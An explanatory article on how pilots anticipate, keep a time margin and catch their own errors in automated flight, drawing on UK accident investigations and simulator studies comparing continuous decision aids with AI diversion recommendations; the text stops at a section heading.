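# Helping pilots plan ahead, keep time in hand and catch their own errors in automated flight

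## Pilots, automation and the three conditions for a good decision

Flight deck automation consists of the systems that fly, navigate or manage an aircraft under the pilots' supervision. On a modern airliner, these systems can handle almost an entire flight with little physical input from the two pilots, who spend much of their time watching them. But if the planned airport closes, a passenger falls ill or an engine stops, the pilots still decide what to do next, often with incomplete information and always with limited fuel. They decide better under three conditions: they have foreseen how the flight may develop and prepared a response (anticipation), they have time in hand to carry it out (the time margin), and they catch their own mistakes while those are still easy to fix (self-monitoring).

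All three conditions came under strain on 3 October 2025, when a Ryanair Boeing 737 left Pisa for Prestwick, in Scotland, as Storm Amy was bringing strong winds to the north of Britain. *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) recounts the flight from the findings of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The crew had expected trouble and loaded extra fuel. They had also chosen Manchester over Glasgow as their alternate, the airport to use if they couldn't land at Prestwick, because Manchester's forecast was better.

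On the first approach, at about 264 feet, the airspeed began to drop and the windshear warning sounded. Windshear is an abrupt change in wind speed or direction, and near the ground it can reduce an aircraft's lift. The captain climbed away. The crew waited in a hold until another 737 landed, then tried again and got a second warning at around 50 feet. They had already told controllers that they would divert to Manchester if another approach failed, but Manchester refused them. The AAIB later found that the airport should have accepted the flight, and attributed the refusal to a communication breakdown there. Glasgow was also reporting windshear, so the crew went to Edinburgh, where they climbed away after a third warning with 2,164 kg of fuel left.

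The pilots calculated that they would reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg of fuel. When they entered Manchester into the flight management computer, it predicted 300 kg. The commander declared a fuel emergency and they flew south, landing with 363 kg against a required final reserve of about 1,100 kg. The AAIB thought the aircraft probably could not have completed another go-around.

The equipment worked, and the computer's fuel prediction was off by 63 kg, compared with at least 137 kg for the crew's own. But the crew had to decide for themselves whether to stay at Edinburgh, where a successful landing could have preserved the reserve, or leave for Manchester, where the weather was better but the fuel would be nearly gone. The commander judged Manchester safer, because one more windshear warning at Edinburgh might have left too little fuel to climb away. Once the aircraft was heading south,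 nobody considered Newcastle, which was closer. The AAIB suggested that the early preference for Manchester may have influenced the crew's thinking, so preparation can limit the options a crew considers as well as speed up the decision.

### Who does what on the flight deck

Airlines divide the work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or by instructing the autopilot, and a pilot monitoring, who talks to controllers, runs checklists and checks what the other pilot does. The captain, or commander, has the final say in either role.

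The AAIB's *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025) traces this division almost minute by minute. In December 2023, the aircraft had crossed the Atlantic from Cancun and was circling near Manchester in high winds. The pilot monitoring asked how long the delay would be, but the controller could not say. The pilot monitoring then told Manchester that they could hold for about ten minutes before thinking about East Midlands, their planned alternate, and called East Midlands, which refused them, and then Birmingham, which accepted them, before asking for the diversion. The commander made the decision to divert.

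Two people is a small crew by historical standards. Boy (2020) reports in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* that transoceanic flights had five technical crew members until the 1950s, when airlines dropped the radio navigator. They dropped the navigator in the 1970s, after inertial navigation arrived, and the flight engineer in the 1980s, after new equipment took over the monitoring of engines and systems. The captain, the first officer and the avionics took over the engineer's tasks. Boy argues that although automation arrived gradually, it changed the nature of the pilot's job from controlling the aircraft's trajectory to managing the systems that controlled it.

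*Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, cites the human factors researcher Earl Wiener, who listed among automation's aims giving pilots more time and mental capacity to manage the flight and perform well in emergencies. The rest of the time, pilots have to monitor the automation, and people are unreliable monitors, especially of equipment that almost never fails. CASA observes that designers knew this and still asked pilots to monitor. Wiener concluded that automation generally removes small errors and creates openings for large ones.

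### Four loops, from half a second to ten minutes

Captain Etienne Tarnowski described the result as four loops of automation, one built on top of another. In each loop, a human or machine controller compares what is happening with what should be happening and corrects the difference. Boy reports the loops' time constants, which are rough measures of how quickly the corrections work.

The innermost loop is flight control, with a time constant of around 500 milliseconds. The autopilot holds one quantity at a time, such as speed or heading, and the pilot checks its behaviour against a chosen value. The next loop, guidance, dates from about the early 1980s and handles several quantities together, with a time constant of around 15 seconds. Navigation followed in the mid-1980s, when engineers joined guidance to flight management, and has a time constant of about one minute. The outermost loop,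 air traffic management, has a time constant of about ten minutes and includes controllers and systems on the ground as well as those on board.

The slowest loop is 1,200 times slower than the fastest, and a diversion mostly involves the slower loops. Pilots couldn't usefully intervene every half second and don't need to, but they do need to find an airport that will take the aircraft. On the 787, 13 minutes passed between the first call to East Midlands and 0741, when a controller approved the route to Birmingham. East Midlands took three of those minutes to refuse the aircraft. The flight plan allowed 984 kg of fuel for about 15 minutes of flight, so the whole exchange used roughly 850 kg. Meanwhile, staff at East Midlands had discovered that they could take a 787. Their controller tried to call the aircraft at 0740 but got no answer.

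### Knowing the situation and choosing a response

Situation awareness is researchers' term for a person's grasp of what is going on. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, use the engineer Mica Endsley's standard account, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, such as a fuel gauge reading of 2,164 kg. Comprehension is working out what the facts mean together, for example that the remaining fuel is less than twice the final reserve and three approaches have already failed because of the wind. Projection is seeing what comes next, such as how much fuel will remain at Manchester.

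A crew can make an error at any level and carry it into the levels above. The 737 crew had the right fuel figure but projected it badly. The 787 crew misunderstood the forecast they had read before leaving Mexico. They believed that the strong winds at Manchester would ease after 0600, but the coded forecast meant that those winds would have set in by then. They added 984 kg of extra fuel, though the aircraft could have carried significantly more.

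To help pilots turn situation awareness into a choice of airport, many airlines train them in a fixed sequence called FOR-DEC. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the framework for research on diversions. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for reflection before the crew commits itself. In the 737's case, the facts would include the fuel and the wind, and the options would include Edinburgh, Manchester and Newcastle. To weigh the risks and benefits, the crew would compare a possible fourth windshear encounter with arriving on almost no fuel. After carrying out the decision, the crew checks whether the plan is working and whether the facts still hold.

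The sequence is designed to slow people down. It makes a crew name facts and alternatives before settling on the first idea that comes up, and it gives the junior pilot a natural point at which to object. It also takes time, which a crew may not have.

Machines can take part in any of these steps, so people can over-rely on them, following a machine when they would have done better not to. Zhang and colleagues also describe under-reliance, which is rejecting help that would have been worth taking. Agreement with a machine is not enough to show either. A pilot who accepts a computer's fuel figure is right to rely on it if the figure is sound. The 737 crew took the computer's 300 kg figure seriously and declared an emergency, and they would have been wrong to stick to their own estimate. Over-reliance can also keep pilots from flying by hand. CASA describes pilots who try to program their way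 out of trouble when they should disconnect the automation and fly, partly because they have lost confidence in their manual skills.

### How the conditions depend on one another

Researchers have mostly studied planning, stress and error detection separately. The links between them are a fairly simple inference from that work, and single incidents can illustrate these links but not prove them.

Preparation saves time. A crew that has already compared the airports around it does not have to start collecting facts when the emergency begins. What it gains shows up in the time margin, which is a subtraction:

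time margin = time until the outcome can no longer be changed − time the crew needs to respond

When the controller approved the 787's diversion, the aircraft had 4,100 kg of fuel. It needed 3,366 kg to reach Birmingham with its final reserve intact. The remaining 734 kg was enough for about 11 minutes of holding, and any further discussion or radio delay would have used some of that time. The AAIB credited the crew with helping to protect their fuel by deciding early to divert.

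Time, in turn, limits stress. A crew with minutes to spare can absorb the startle and surprise of an event and talk through the options before acting. Stress takes up attention that pilots need to monitor themselves. Under pressure, they can easily stop checking their own arithmetic, since no alarm sounds when they do. The human factors researcher René Amalberti considered such self-monitoring central to safe work. He held that experts control risk partly by keeping track of their own limits.

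When pilots catch an error, they revise the plan. The 737 crew compared their fuel estimate with the computer's, found a gap of 200 to 400 kg and declared an emergency. The check worked, but it came so late that the crew could still get priority from air traffic control but do little about the fuel.

The same links can run the other way. Nguyen and colleagues describe how the pilot's mental model, the working picture of the situation, first drifts from reality without the pilot noticing. New events do not correct the picture, because the pilot interprets them to fit it. When something happens that cannot fit, the picture collapses and the pilot has to rebuild it in a hurry, if there is time. So a failure of self-monitoring uses up the time margin, the lost time adds stress, and stress makes the next error harder to catch.

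A fuel leak on another Ryanair 737, flying from Venice to Manchester in April 2025, shows the first part of that sequence. According to the AAIB findings in AeroInside's *Ryanair B38M near London on Apr 24th 2025, fuel leak*, the pilots delayed the diagnosis by balancing the fuel between tanks from memory without considering a leak. Once they had confirmed the leak, they chose not to follow the checklist through to shutting down the affected engine. They diverted to London Stansted and used reverse thrust on landing, which the AAIB (2026) concluded increased the risk of fire.

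Events outside the flight deck can also reduce a crew's margin. The 787 crew misread a forecast, but they also met windshear at Birmingham, and a controller with a heavy workload then put another aircraft ahead of them. They flew 53 nautical miles to their second approach instead of the 25 they had expected, which used about 400 kg of extra fuel. They landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, below their reserve of 1,911 kg.

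### What the machine can contribute

One of the two ways a machine can help is by supplying contextual information, selected for its relevance to the current situation and the pilot's task. This mainly helps pilots anticipate. For example, a map display that draws a ring to show how far the aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel, or shows the weather at selected airports, lets a crew see its options narrowing before it has to choose among them.

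The other contribution is failure management, in which the machine detects a fault, contains it where possible, reports it and shares the response with the crew. This mainly increases the time margin. Early detection leaves more time before the outcome is fixed, and an alert with an electronic checklist shortens the time the crew needs. The benefit depends on a sound handover to the crew. The best-known case of a handover going wrong is the loss of an Air France A330 in 2009, after its autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic.

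Self-monitoring draws on both. The fuel prediction that exposed the 737 crew's error was contextual information. On a cargo 737 approaching Edinburgh in May 2025, a cabin altitude warning alerted the crew to the danger but not to the wrong setting that caused it. The AAIB reports that the crew put on oxygen masks and made an emergency descent. Only after levelling off did the commander find that both switches for the air conditioning packs, which pressurise the cabin, were off. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) proposes a cockpit guidance system, built on a language model, that would point more directly to the error. Its design requirements include an immediate sound and visual cue for a pilot who forgets to retract the landing gear.

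Both kinds of help are limited to what the machine has data about. No display on the 737 could probably have predicted that Manchester would turn the flight away, since investigators could not establish afterwards how the airport had reached that decision. But Manchester had already taken 19 diversions that day, and a machine could show a crew a running count of diversions before they need to ask.

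## Planning ahead during normal flight

Pilots spend much of a quiet flight working out where the aircraft will be in a few minutes' time. For descents they have long used two rules of thumb, which Etherington, Kramer and colleagues explain in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*. The first is to allow three miles for every 1,000 feet the aircraft must lose, so a descent of 10,000 feet should start 30 miles out. The second is to multiply the ground speed in knots by five to get the rate of descent, in feet per minute, for a three-degree slope. At 300 knots, that is 1,500 feet per minute. If the instrument shows only 1,000, the pilot can tell well in advance that the aircraft will arrive too high.

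The Flight Safety Foundation's *Mechanism of Operational Resilience* (2022) extends anticipation beyond projecting the flight path to watching for triggers, the events that should make a crew reconsider its plan. If pilots hear on the radio that the aircraft ahead has diverted, they can start thinking about their own diversion. Crews also keep an alternative plan ready, decide in advance what would make them switch to it, and rehearse the switch. At an airport where a north wind tends to bring windshear on one runway, a crew might load extra fuel, talk through a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) and look out for blowing dust during the approach.

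The Foundation argues for doing this early because a crew relying on monitoring alone may notice a fast change too late to react. It also recommends preparing for problems that nobody can identify in advance. For example, pilots can plan how they would go around from several heights without knowing what might force them to.

In *Anticipatory Processes in Critical Flight Situations*, Kallus and Tropper (2007) describe a loop in which the pilot acts expecting a certain effect, compares the result with that expectation, and corrects any difference. They hold that most such expectations form unconsciously, which makes a wrong one hard to notice.

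### What pilots say they do

Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, interviewed three experienced pilots about diversions. Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience Through Appropriation*, reported on eight pilots, who averaged 10,279 flying hours. Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth had been a fighter pilot and test-flew passenger aircraft. Some quotations appear in both papers, so the larger study evidently includes the original three pilots and does not independently confirm what they said.

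Each session lasted about two hours. For the first half hour, the pilot recounted one difficult diversion, or a simulator exercise if the pilot had never diverted. The interviewers drew a timeline as the pilot talked, asked for corrections, and then asked what information the pilot had used and what the goals had been. They then demonstrated two mock-ups of a diversion aid, using the case of a passenger with a heart attack. The first, Global Suggestions, recommends airports by ranking those nearby on criteria the pilot sets, such as flight time and runway length. The second, Local Hints, shows a table of nearby airports throughout the flight and flags entries that need attention, but does not rank them.

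The pilots described starting to make decisions well before an emergency. They try to increase their time margin by making more time available and reducing the time they need. If the forecast is poor, they carry more fuel. They prepare an alternate and keep checking that they can still use it. One pilot, bound for Hamburg with Hanover as his alternate, landed at an airport on the way instead. He reasoned that half of Hamburg's traffic might also divert to Hanover, and that holding there for a while would leave him no option but Hanover. Another pilot recalled an incident at Nice in which the crew needed no help when it had to decide, because "we just executed our plan".

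Pilots who don't plan ahead have to start choosing an airport late. Pilots told Zhang and colleagues that when time was short, they mostly checked whether the first available airport was good enough.

Five of the eight pilots shown the mock-ups praised being able to plan ahead in normal flight, which only Local Hints was designed to support. But five preferred Global Suggestions overall, and two preferred Local Hints. Global Suggestions looked less cluttered, and its ranking made the good options obvious. Most of the pilots apparently hadn't noticed that its designers meant it only for emergencies. They had watched a demonstration over a video call and couldn't try either design themselves.

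The interviews are decent evidence of how pilots think about diversions, but weak evidence of which tool would help them. A later experiment with 32 pilots examined that second question. The interviews do provide one practical argument for continuous support. One pilot estimated that he had had four or five diversions in twelve years, and doubted that pilots would be open to a system they only started using during a diversion.

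### Extending a trend

The simplest predictive display takes what the aircraft is doing now and carries it forward:

x(t+τ) = x(t) + vτ + ½aτ²

Here x(t) is the present value of some quantity, v is how fast it is changing, a is how fast that rate is changing, and τ is how far ahead the display predicts. If an aircraft is flying at 150 knots and slowing by a steady 1.5 knots per second, a is zero, and in ten seconds the speed will be 150 − 1.5 × 10 = 135 knots. Many airliners show this predicted speed with an arrow beside the speed scale, so the pilot doesn't have to judge the trend by watching numbers change.

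If the flaps are extending and the deceleration grows by 0.2 knots per second every second, the last term of the formula is ½ × (−0.2) × 10², or −10 knots, and the speed in ten seconds will be 125 knots. An arrow that leaves out this term still points to 135. If instead the deceleration is steady but the pilot adds thrust after four seconds to hold the speed, it stays at 144 knots. Even the full formula would not give this speed, because it has no term for what the pilot does next.

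The errors also grow quickly with look-ahead time. Doubling it to 20 seconds quadruples the missing term to 40 knots. Extending the original steady trend to five minutes gives an impossible speed of minus 300 knots.

A less extreme version of this mistake occurs in ordinary descents. Etherington and colleagues had airline crews fly a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. The flight management computer had planned a descent at around 290 knots, then a shallower stretch to slow the aircraft to 250 knots before it crossed the CAMRN waypoint at 11,000 feet. Then a controller told the crew to slow down early. Jets have trouble slowing and descending at once, so the aircraft flew the shallow stretch first and ended up above its planned path. On the display, a line extending the aircraft's current flight angle passed well above the waypoint.

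But the shallow stretch would end once the speed had settled, and the aircraft would then descend more steeply and meet the planned path at CAMRN without any help. All the pilots who had only the standard display unnecessarily put out the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, and forced the aircraft back onto the path.

### Showing what the automation will do next

The NASA-developed display that Etherington and colleagues were testing replaces the straight-line trend with a calculation based on the aircraft's performance, the weather and the autopilot's settings. It draws the next five minutes of flight as a green line alongside the planned route in magenta. Green circles mark where the autopilot will change mode (the rule it follows, such as holding an altitude or tracking the planned descent). The line changes immediately when the pilot selects a new speed or extends the flaps.

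An accident at Bangalore in 1990 shows why a pilot might want to see the next mode as well as the current one. Bishop, Harrington, Leveson and Rose recount it in a chapter of Koglbauer and Biede-Straussberger's *Aerospace Psychology and Human Factors* (2025). The pilot of an Airbus A320 selected a lower altitude while coming in to land, probably unaware that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because it was that close, the selection put the automation into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose down. He discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

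In NASA's test, 20 pilots in ten crews from three airlines flew a full-motion simulator with displays modelled on the Boeing 787's. The green line showed pilots that they would meet both the speed and the altitude limits at CAMRN, so they did not need the speed brakes. That saved 500 pounds (about 230 kg) of fuel over a descent of 8,000 feet. Pilots in the two crew roles gave the display average acceptability ratings of 6.1 and 6.2 out of 7, and its usability scores were 81.5 and 85 out of 100. The pilots reported no increase in workload.

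These results are good, but the pilots saved fuel in a situation they already knew how to interpret. Before the test, the researchers had shown them a video of the same arrival with the same instruction to slow down, and had demonstrated it again in a practice flight. Also, when workload rose, many of the pilots forgot about the display and went back to the speed brakes.

Etherington and colleagues expect that more training and daily use would help, and they may be right. But the pilot at Bangalore was also busy, and did not closely watch the mode indications he already had. Bishop and her co-authors argue that a better display is often the wrong remedy for this kind of confusion, and that changing the automation may work better. Removing mode changes that the pilot did not ask for looks safer where engineers can do it, because it works even when nobody is looking at the screen.

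The green line is also calculated as if the flaps and landing gear will stay in their current positions, though the pilot is certain to move them during any approach. *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, by Van Geel, Borst and colleagues, describes a side view of the flight path that shows how these changes affect the aircraft's performance and energy limits. Etherington and colleagues suggest extending the prediction past five minutes, to the next waypoint with a speed or altitude limit, when conditions are changing a lot.

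### Asking "what if"

A prediction based on the current plan doesn't show how a different plan would turn out, so pilots also need to be able to change an assumption and see the result. Airliners already let them do this in a basic way. The Ryanair crew bound for Prestwick used this feature to check their fuel for Manchester, but only after the third windshear warning. If they had checked during the cruise how much fuel would remain at Manchester after three failed approaches, they would have had far more airports to choose from.

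One of the pilots interviewed by Storath and colleagues thought of using Local Hints during a normal flight, selecting a medical emergency to see how his options would change. The mock-up's emergency mode reassesses every airport for the chosen problem. For instance, it warns the crew if an airport's helicopter ambulance is likely to be unavailable, and it gives less weight to heavy traffic because a crew that declares an emergency gets priority.

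Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested something similar in a simulator. Eight helicopter pilots used three displays to fly between targets while avoiding bad weather. The basic display was a map. The second recommended the shortest safe route with no more than one turn. The third let pilots try out turning points. It highlighted the safe area, drew ellipses around the direct route to show which points would add one, two, three or four kilometres, and recalculated the distance when the pilot picked a point.

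The researchers then gave pilots problems that the software could not solve. In some, the best route ran through a gap between two storms and needed two turns. In others, a new storm appeared on the map but not in the software's calculations. Pilots faced 16 of these problems with each display.

| Display | Best route chosen, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Basic map | 14 |
| Recommended route | 6 |
| Turning points to try out | 14 |

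The recommendation made the pilots' route choices worse. The display for trying out turning points didn't, but pilots did no better with it than with the basic map, so the experiment gives no evidence that testing alternatives improved their choices in these situations. The display may have helped in ways that a count of best routes can't measure, and the sample was small, with only eight pilots, some of whom had only private licences.

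The pilots still preferred the recommendation, particularly in the situations it handled badly, and this should worry designers more. Designers therefore need to measure performance as well as collect opinions, even when ratings are as high as those for NASA's green line. Users can also judge a tool too harshly. In the foreword to Koglbauer and Biede-Straussberger's *Aviation Psychology* (2021), Peter Jorna recalls a simulation in which air traffic controllers reported more workload with automated support, while their heart rates and pupils indicated less effort.

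### Training pilots to anticipate

Pilots can also learn to anticipate without new equipment. An Austrian research project trained private pilots to recover from stalls, spins and unusual attitudes by anticipating what they should see outside the aircraft. Researchers measured 33 pilots' flying performance, heart activity, skin response, workload and emotion in a simulator and in real flight. Performance improved in both settings, and the pilots' patterns of arousal changed. In *Simulator Training Improves Pilots' Procedural Memory and Generalization of Behavior*, Koglbauer studied 31 pilots and found that the benefits of simulator practice carried over to a critical situation that was new to them.

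These results show that pilots can learn to foresee the effects of their actions, and that the skill carries over from a simulator to a real aircraft. They provide little direct evidence about diversions, because recovering from a spin takes seconds and depends on well-practised movements, while choosing an airport takes minutes and depends on facts that differ each time.

Practice can also be too predictable. In a simulator study by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the loss of control surprised them than when they expected it. In a follow-up, two groups of ten pilots practised handling the same failures, one in a fixed and predictable way and the other with variety and surprise. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that the results were "very promising" for the varied training. She argues that pilots who can't guess what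 is coming have to make sense of what they see, and so build better mental models.

### Preparing for the wrong event

Pilots can be confident about what they expect and still be wrong. In a black hole approach, a pilot flies at night toward a faintly lit runway surrounded by darkness, which can make the pilot feel too high. A pilot who trusts that feeling may descend too fast and hit the ground short of the runway.

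Kallus and Tropper had military pilots fly this approach in a simulator based on the F-16. Of the 21 with usable heart recordings, ten landed, six had problems and five crashed. Heart rates were nearly identical at the start but rose much more in the pilots who went on to crash. In a second study, with a simulated PC-7 turboprop, five of 15 private and professional pilots crashed, and their heart rates were already higher ten miles from the runway.

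Kallus and Tropper take this to mean that the pilots who crashed were anticipating trouble without being aware of it. If so, training them to notice their own state might have led them to go around. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers formed them after seeing who crashed. Pilots who were flying badly may simply have been working harder.

An easier defence is to check height against distance from the runway, which doesn't depend on how the approach feels. By the rule of three miles per 1,000 feet, an aircraft three miles out should be about 1,000 feet above the runway. A pilot who sees from the altimeter that the aircraft is well below that height has a reason to climb, whatever the view outside suggests. A go-around rehearsed for any other cause will also work here.

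Crews sometimes persist with a plan that was sound when they made it after the facts have changed, which is known as plan continuation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378, which left Crete for Hanover in 2000. The landing gear did not fully retract after take-off, and the extra drag increased fuel consumption. The captain could have landed at Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The fuel ran out and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway.

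A prediction that assumes normal conditions can make this kind of persistence look reasonable. Suppose an aircraft has 7,000 kg of fuel, two hours to fly and a normal consumption of 2,500 kg an hour. The computer predicts 2,000 kg on arrival. A fault then raises consumption to 3,500 kg an hour, enough to empty the tanks by arrival, but the computer still assumes the normal rate for the rest of the flight. After an hour it predicts 1,000 kg on arrival. The prediction falls steadily but remains too high until the tanks are empty.

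One of the pilots interviewed in 2022 wanted the system to recalculate everything that depends on fuel consumption if a mechanical fault increases it. The crew would still have to act on the new figure, and a captain who wants to reach Vienna may find reasons not to. The Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to set the conditions for switching plans beforehand, which helps because they make the judgement before they are strongly committed to continuing. In the example, the pilots might agree to land at the nearest suitable airport if the predicted arrival fuel drops by 500 kg without explanation. Even with the faulty prediction, the pilots would learn that the limit had been reached after half an hour, with 5,250 kg still on board, provided the warning stands out from the other alerts.

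## An experiment on early hints and last-minute recommendations

Zhang and colleagues used a flight simulator to compare a tool that helps pilots throughout the flight with one that proposes an airport once something has gone wrong. The interviews about diversions had not settled which leads to better decisions. The experiment recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Most were first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours, and ten had never carried out a diversion. Each pilot used one of four versions of the same tool, with eight pilots to a version. They all faced the same three emergencies, thought aloud, and announced where they would divert.

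### Forward and backward reasoning

The experiment is based on the distinction between forward and backward reasoning, which Zhang (2025) explains in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*. In forward reasoning, a pilot starts from facts such as the fuel, the weather and the passenger's condition, and works towards a choice of airport. In backward reasoning, the pilot starts from an airport that someone or something has proposed and checks whether it is suitable.

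Zhang argues that proposing an airport gives the pilot an extra job, although it looks like the greater help because it seems to save most of the work. The pilot still has to make the decision, and also has to review the recommendation. The review takes effort and is easy to do badly. For example, a pilot who asks whether anything is wrong with Hanover will probably look for the answer on the same screen that displayed the recommendation.

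Zhang's experiments with lay people support part of this. In one, 200 people judged a person's profession from a short biography with the help of an AI's suggestion. Explaining the suggestion reduced over-reliance on it when the biographies were easy, but helped less as they got harder, and tended to increase over-reliance on the hardest. Zhang interprets this as people having little to check the suggestion against when they are very unsure of the answer. In another experiment, 47 people made 50 such judgements, and their over-reliance grew over time, even among those who did five at a time with breaks of at least an hour. Pilots would use a tool for years. They also know much more about airports than these volunteers knew about guessing professions, so they may be better at spotting a bad suggestion.

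### Four versions of one tool

The tool ran on a tablet beside the simulator. It showed a map of nearby airports and a table listing each airport's runways and weather, the flight time to it and the fuel remaining on arrival. Pilots with the baseline version got the table without colouring or ranking, and only once an emergency had begun.

The recommendations version resembled the Global Suggestions mock-up from the interviews. Pilots opened it only in an emergency, and it labelled up to three of the highest-scoring airports as recommended. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.

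Continuous support resembled the other mock-up, Local Hints. In normal flight it highlighted anything that could cause trouble in most diversions, such as a wet runway. It might highlight a crosswind of 16 knots only after an engine failure. A fourth version combined hints in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers tuned by hand, without machine learning:

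score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each subscore s measures how far an airport exceeds or misses one criterion, and each weight w sets how much that criterion counts. The subscores are piecewise linear, with a steeper slope below the requirement than above it, so an airport loses more by falling short than it gains by exceeding the requirement by the same amount.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The subscore is the surplus or shortfall as a fraction of the requirement, and a shortfall is tripled.

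| Criterion | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on landing (needs 40 minutes, weight 0.6) | 60 minutes: +0.50 | 50 minutes: +0.25 |
| Runway (needs 2,000 m, weight 0.4) | 1,800 m: 3 × −0.10 = −0.30 | 2,400 m: +0.20 |
| Score | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Airport B ranks first. If shortfalls counted only once, Airport A would rank first with 0.26, despite its short runway. The formula also covers only the factors it has terms for, so Airport B would still score 0.23 if twenty aircraft were waiting to land there.

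### Three diversions

The researchers first discussed their scenarios with four other pilots. In one scenario, an engine fails as the aircraft climbs away from Geneva towards London. The tool recommends Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice. The researchers put this scenario first so that pilots would begin to trust the tool. Thirty of the 32 pilots went there.

In the second scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The tool recommends Casablanca, the closest airport. The four advisers had said they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected pilots to resist the recommendation. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table also chose it, so the tool's advice can't have made much difference.

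In the third, a power cut closes Hamburg about an hour before a flight from Egypt is due to land there. The tool recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. Many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, as happened in the real closure that one of the interviewed pilots described, but the tool had no traffic data. The researchers had told pilots beforehand that it did not account for anything missing from its table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

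### How quickly pilots decided

The difference in reasoning was clearest in the medical emergency. Five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared in normal flight, typically to go to Casablanca if something urgent happened. In the combined group, six pilots already favoured an airport and took the tool's recommendation as confirmation. Pilots who had only the recommendation were more likely to start from it and then check it against the table.

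The combined group decided 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, although both got the same recommendation. The recommendations-only group probably spent much of the extra time reviewing it. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster and a p-value of 0.073. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions didn't affect decision time, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Pilots with the plain table took about as long as those with only recommendations or only hints. Pilots in a hurry mostly checked the nearest airport, which they needed little help to do.

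After the engine failure, pilots compared several airports in more detail, and all three AI versions saved time against the baseline.

| Version | Time saved | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | −4 to 174 | 0.066 |
| Continuous support | 99 seconds | 10 to 188 | 0.025 |
| Both | 119 seconds | 30 to 208 | 0.006 |

The three AI versions did not differ significantly. Pilots were, if anything, slightly slower with recommendations alone than with hints, which is surprising because recommendations give them an answer. In the airport closure, pilots had plenty of time and used it, and decision times did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.66).

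Timing started when a pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode. By then, pilots with continuous support had already had a couple of minutes with the table. This is a reasonable way to measure, because pilots can spare a minute much more easily in quiet cruise than in an emergency. But it leaves open whether those pilots gained from the hints or just from seeing the table early. A fifth group, with the plain table from the start of the flight, could have separated these two effects.

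### Who thought of the traffic at Hanover

Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering its traffic. When pilots asked about the traffic, or expected it to be manageable, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of capacity, as a controller would have. They also recorded why the other pilots avoided Hanover.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
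|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

To compare recommendations with the baseline, they used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups because it counts every possible outcome. Seven of the 16 pilots in these two groups chose Hanover. If the version made no difference, those seven could have fallen into the two groups in any combination, and there are 11,440 ways to pick seven pilots out of 16. In 28 × 8 = 224 of them, six of the seven are in the recommendations group. In another 8, all seven are. The chance of a split at least this lopsided is therefore:

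(224 + 8) / 11,440 = 232 / 11,440 = 0.02

This is a one-sided test, which counts only splits with more Hanover choices in the recommendations group. A two-sided test would give 0.04. The other two AI versions did not differ significantly from the baseline, with p-values of 0.14 for continuous support and 0.28 for the combination. The usual correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, so the result of 0.02 would just miss significance.

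There is fairly good evidence that recommendations alone were worse than a plain table on this measure. Designers also need to know whether they were worse than hints. Zhang and colleagues did not test that, so the calculation here is mine. Ten of the 16 pilots in those two groups chose Hanover, and there are 8,008 ways to pick ten out of 16. In 2,436 of them, at least six are in the recommendations group, so a gap of six to four or larger in the same direction would occur by chance about three times in ten (p ≈ 0.30).

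With only eight pilots in each group, the experiment could detect only very large differences, so hints and recommendations may still differ in risk. Four of the eight pilots in the continuous support group chose Hanover, so all eight in the recommendations group would have had to choose it for the difference to be significant. If the true rates were 75% and 50%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in nine. A reliable test would need around 50 pilots in each group.

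Small groups can also differ in makeup by chance. Half of the pilots with continuous support had never carried out a diversion, compared with a quarter in each of the other groups.

The right-hand column of the table weakens the main result a little. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, without noticing the traffic. If only the pilots who gave traffic as their reason are counted, the baseline leads recommendations by five to two, with a p-value of 0.16. The measure also counts one baseline pilot as over-reliant, though that pilot had no AI to rely on, so it might be better to call it a measure of who overlooked the traffic.

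Recommendations probably narrowed what pilots thought about. Three pilots in that group, including the two who noticed the traffic, set the recommendations aside and thought for themselves. The helicopter pilots tested by Friesen and colleagues also chose worse routes when a display recommended one. But at Hanover, none of the three AI versions beat the plain table, and the closure was not urgent, so a faster tool would have helped pilots little.

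### How red highlights steered pilots

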